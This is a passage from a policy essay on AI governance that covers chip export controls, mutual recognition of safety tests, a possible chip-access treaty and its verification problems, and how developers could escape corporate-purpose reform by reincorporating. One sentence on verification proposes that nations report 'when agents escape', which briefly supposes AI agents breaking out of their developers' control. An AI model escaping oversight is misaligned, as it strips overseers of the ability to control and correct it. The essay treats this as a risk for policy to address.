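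Anthropic is among the strongest supporters of chip controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the company, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies have a large lead in computing power and should not squander it. The company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei's November essay supports three bills to tighten the controls and argues that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If so, chip controls make it easier for the US to adopt a domestic mandate without losing its lead, and using the whole lead to develop AI faster would waste the extra time the controls provide.

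### Common standards and treaties

Countries that already agree on most safety rules could recognise each other's tests. A developer that passed in the United States would not have to repeat the tests in the European Union, so it would have less reason to prefer one place over the other. CSIS found four measures that recur in American state bills and international frameworks: having a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and mitigating them.

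The EU and the American states agree less on what those measures should cover. The EU includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights, while the state bills focus on disasters that cause more than 50 or 100 deaths, depending on the bill, or over $1 billion in damage. An American test might therefore leave out risks that European law requires a developer to assess. Mutual recognition also lets companies choose the most lenient tester. Aviation authorities had long relied on each other's approvals, but after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Europe's regulator insisted on its own review before letting the aircraft fly again.

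A treaty could cover countries that mutual recognition leaves out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that hadn't joined. That reduced the advantage of staying out, and every country eventually joined. An AI treaty could similarly let only its members buy the most advanced chips.

Verification would be harder than it was for those chemicals. Inspectors can count chips, and a very large data center is difficult to hide because of its power supply. But inspectors cannot see from outside whether the chips are running a safety test or training a forbidden model, and a better algorithm might let a country break the limit with fewer chips. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could look inside, but the United States and China would each have to open their most secret laboratories to people the other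 trusted, and both would worry about spying. The two countries might start with something easier to check, such as registering large data centers and reporting when agents escape.

### How corporate-purpose reform leaks

Corporate-purpose reform has the same problem, because a company can change its legal home without moving its staff. American courts generally apply the law of the state of incorporation to directors' duties. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and Tesla followed that year. If Delaware required AI developers to be public benefit corporations, a developer could reincorporate in Nevada by winning a shareholder vote and filing some paperwork.

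A federal charter like the one Jayapal proposes would stop developers from moving between states. A developer might then put itself under a foreign parent company. Congress has addressed a similar tactic in tax law, which treats a foreign parent as American if the old company's shareholders own at least 80% of it. Congress could write the same test into a corporate-purpose law, but the test would not cover a company that had always been foreign.

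Corporate-purpose reform would also leave American boards facing foreign competition, and a full duty to the public could even give them a reason to go ahead. Directors with that duty would have to count the added danger abroad. If they expected half of the development they gave up to move to foreign companies whose work is twice as dangerous, they would conclude that waiting does not reduce the total danger.

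Since no one can measure the leakage rate well, a board that wants to launch can choose a high estimate and sincerely believe it. Under a mandate, legislators would make that estimate instead. They might also get it wrong, but they could hear evidence from people who don't profit from the launch, and they could lower the rate by tightening chip controls or negotiating with other governments.
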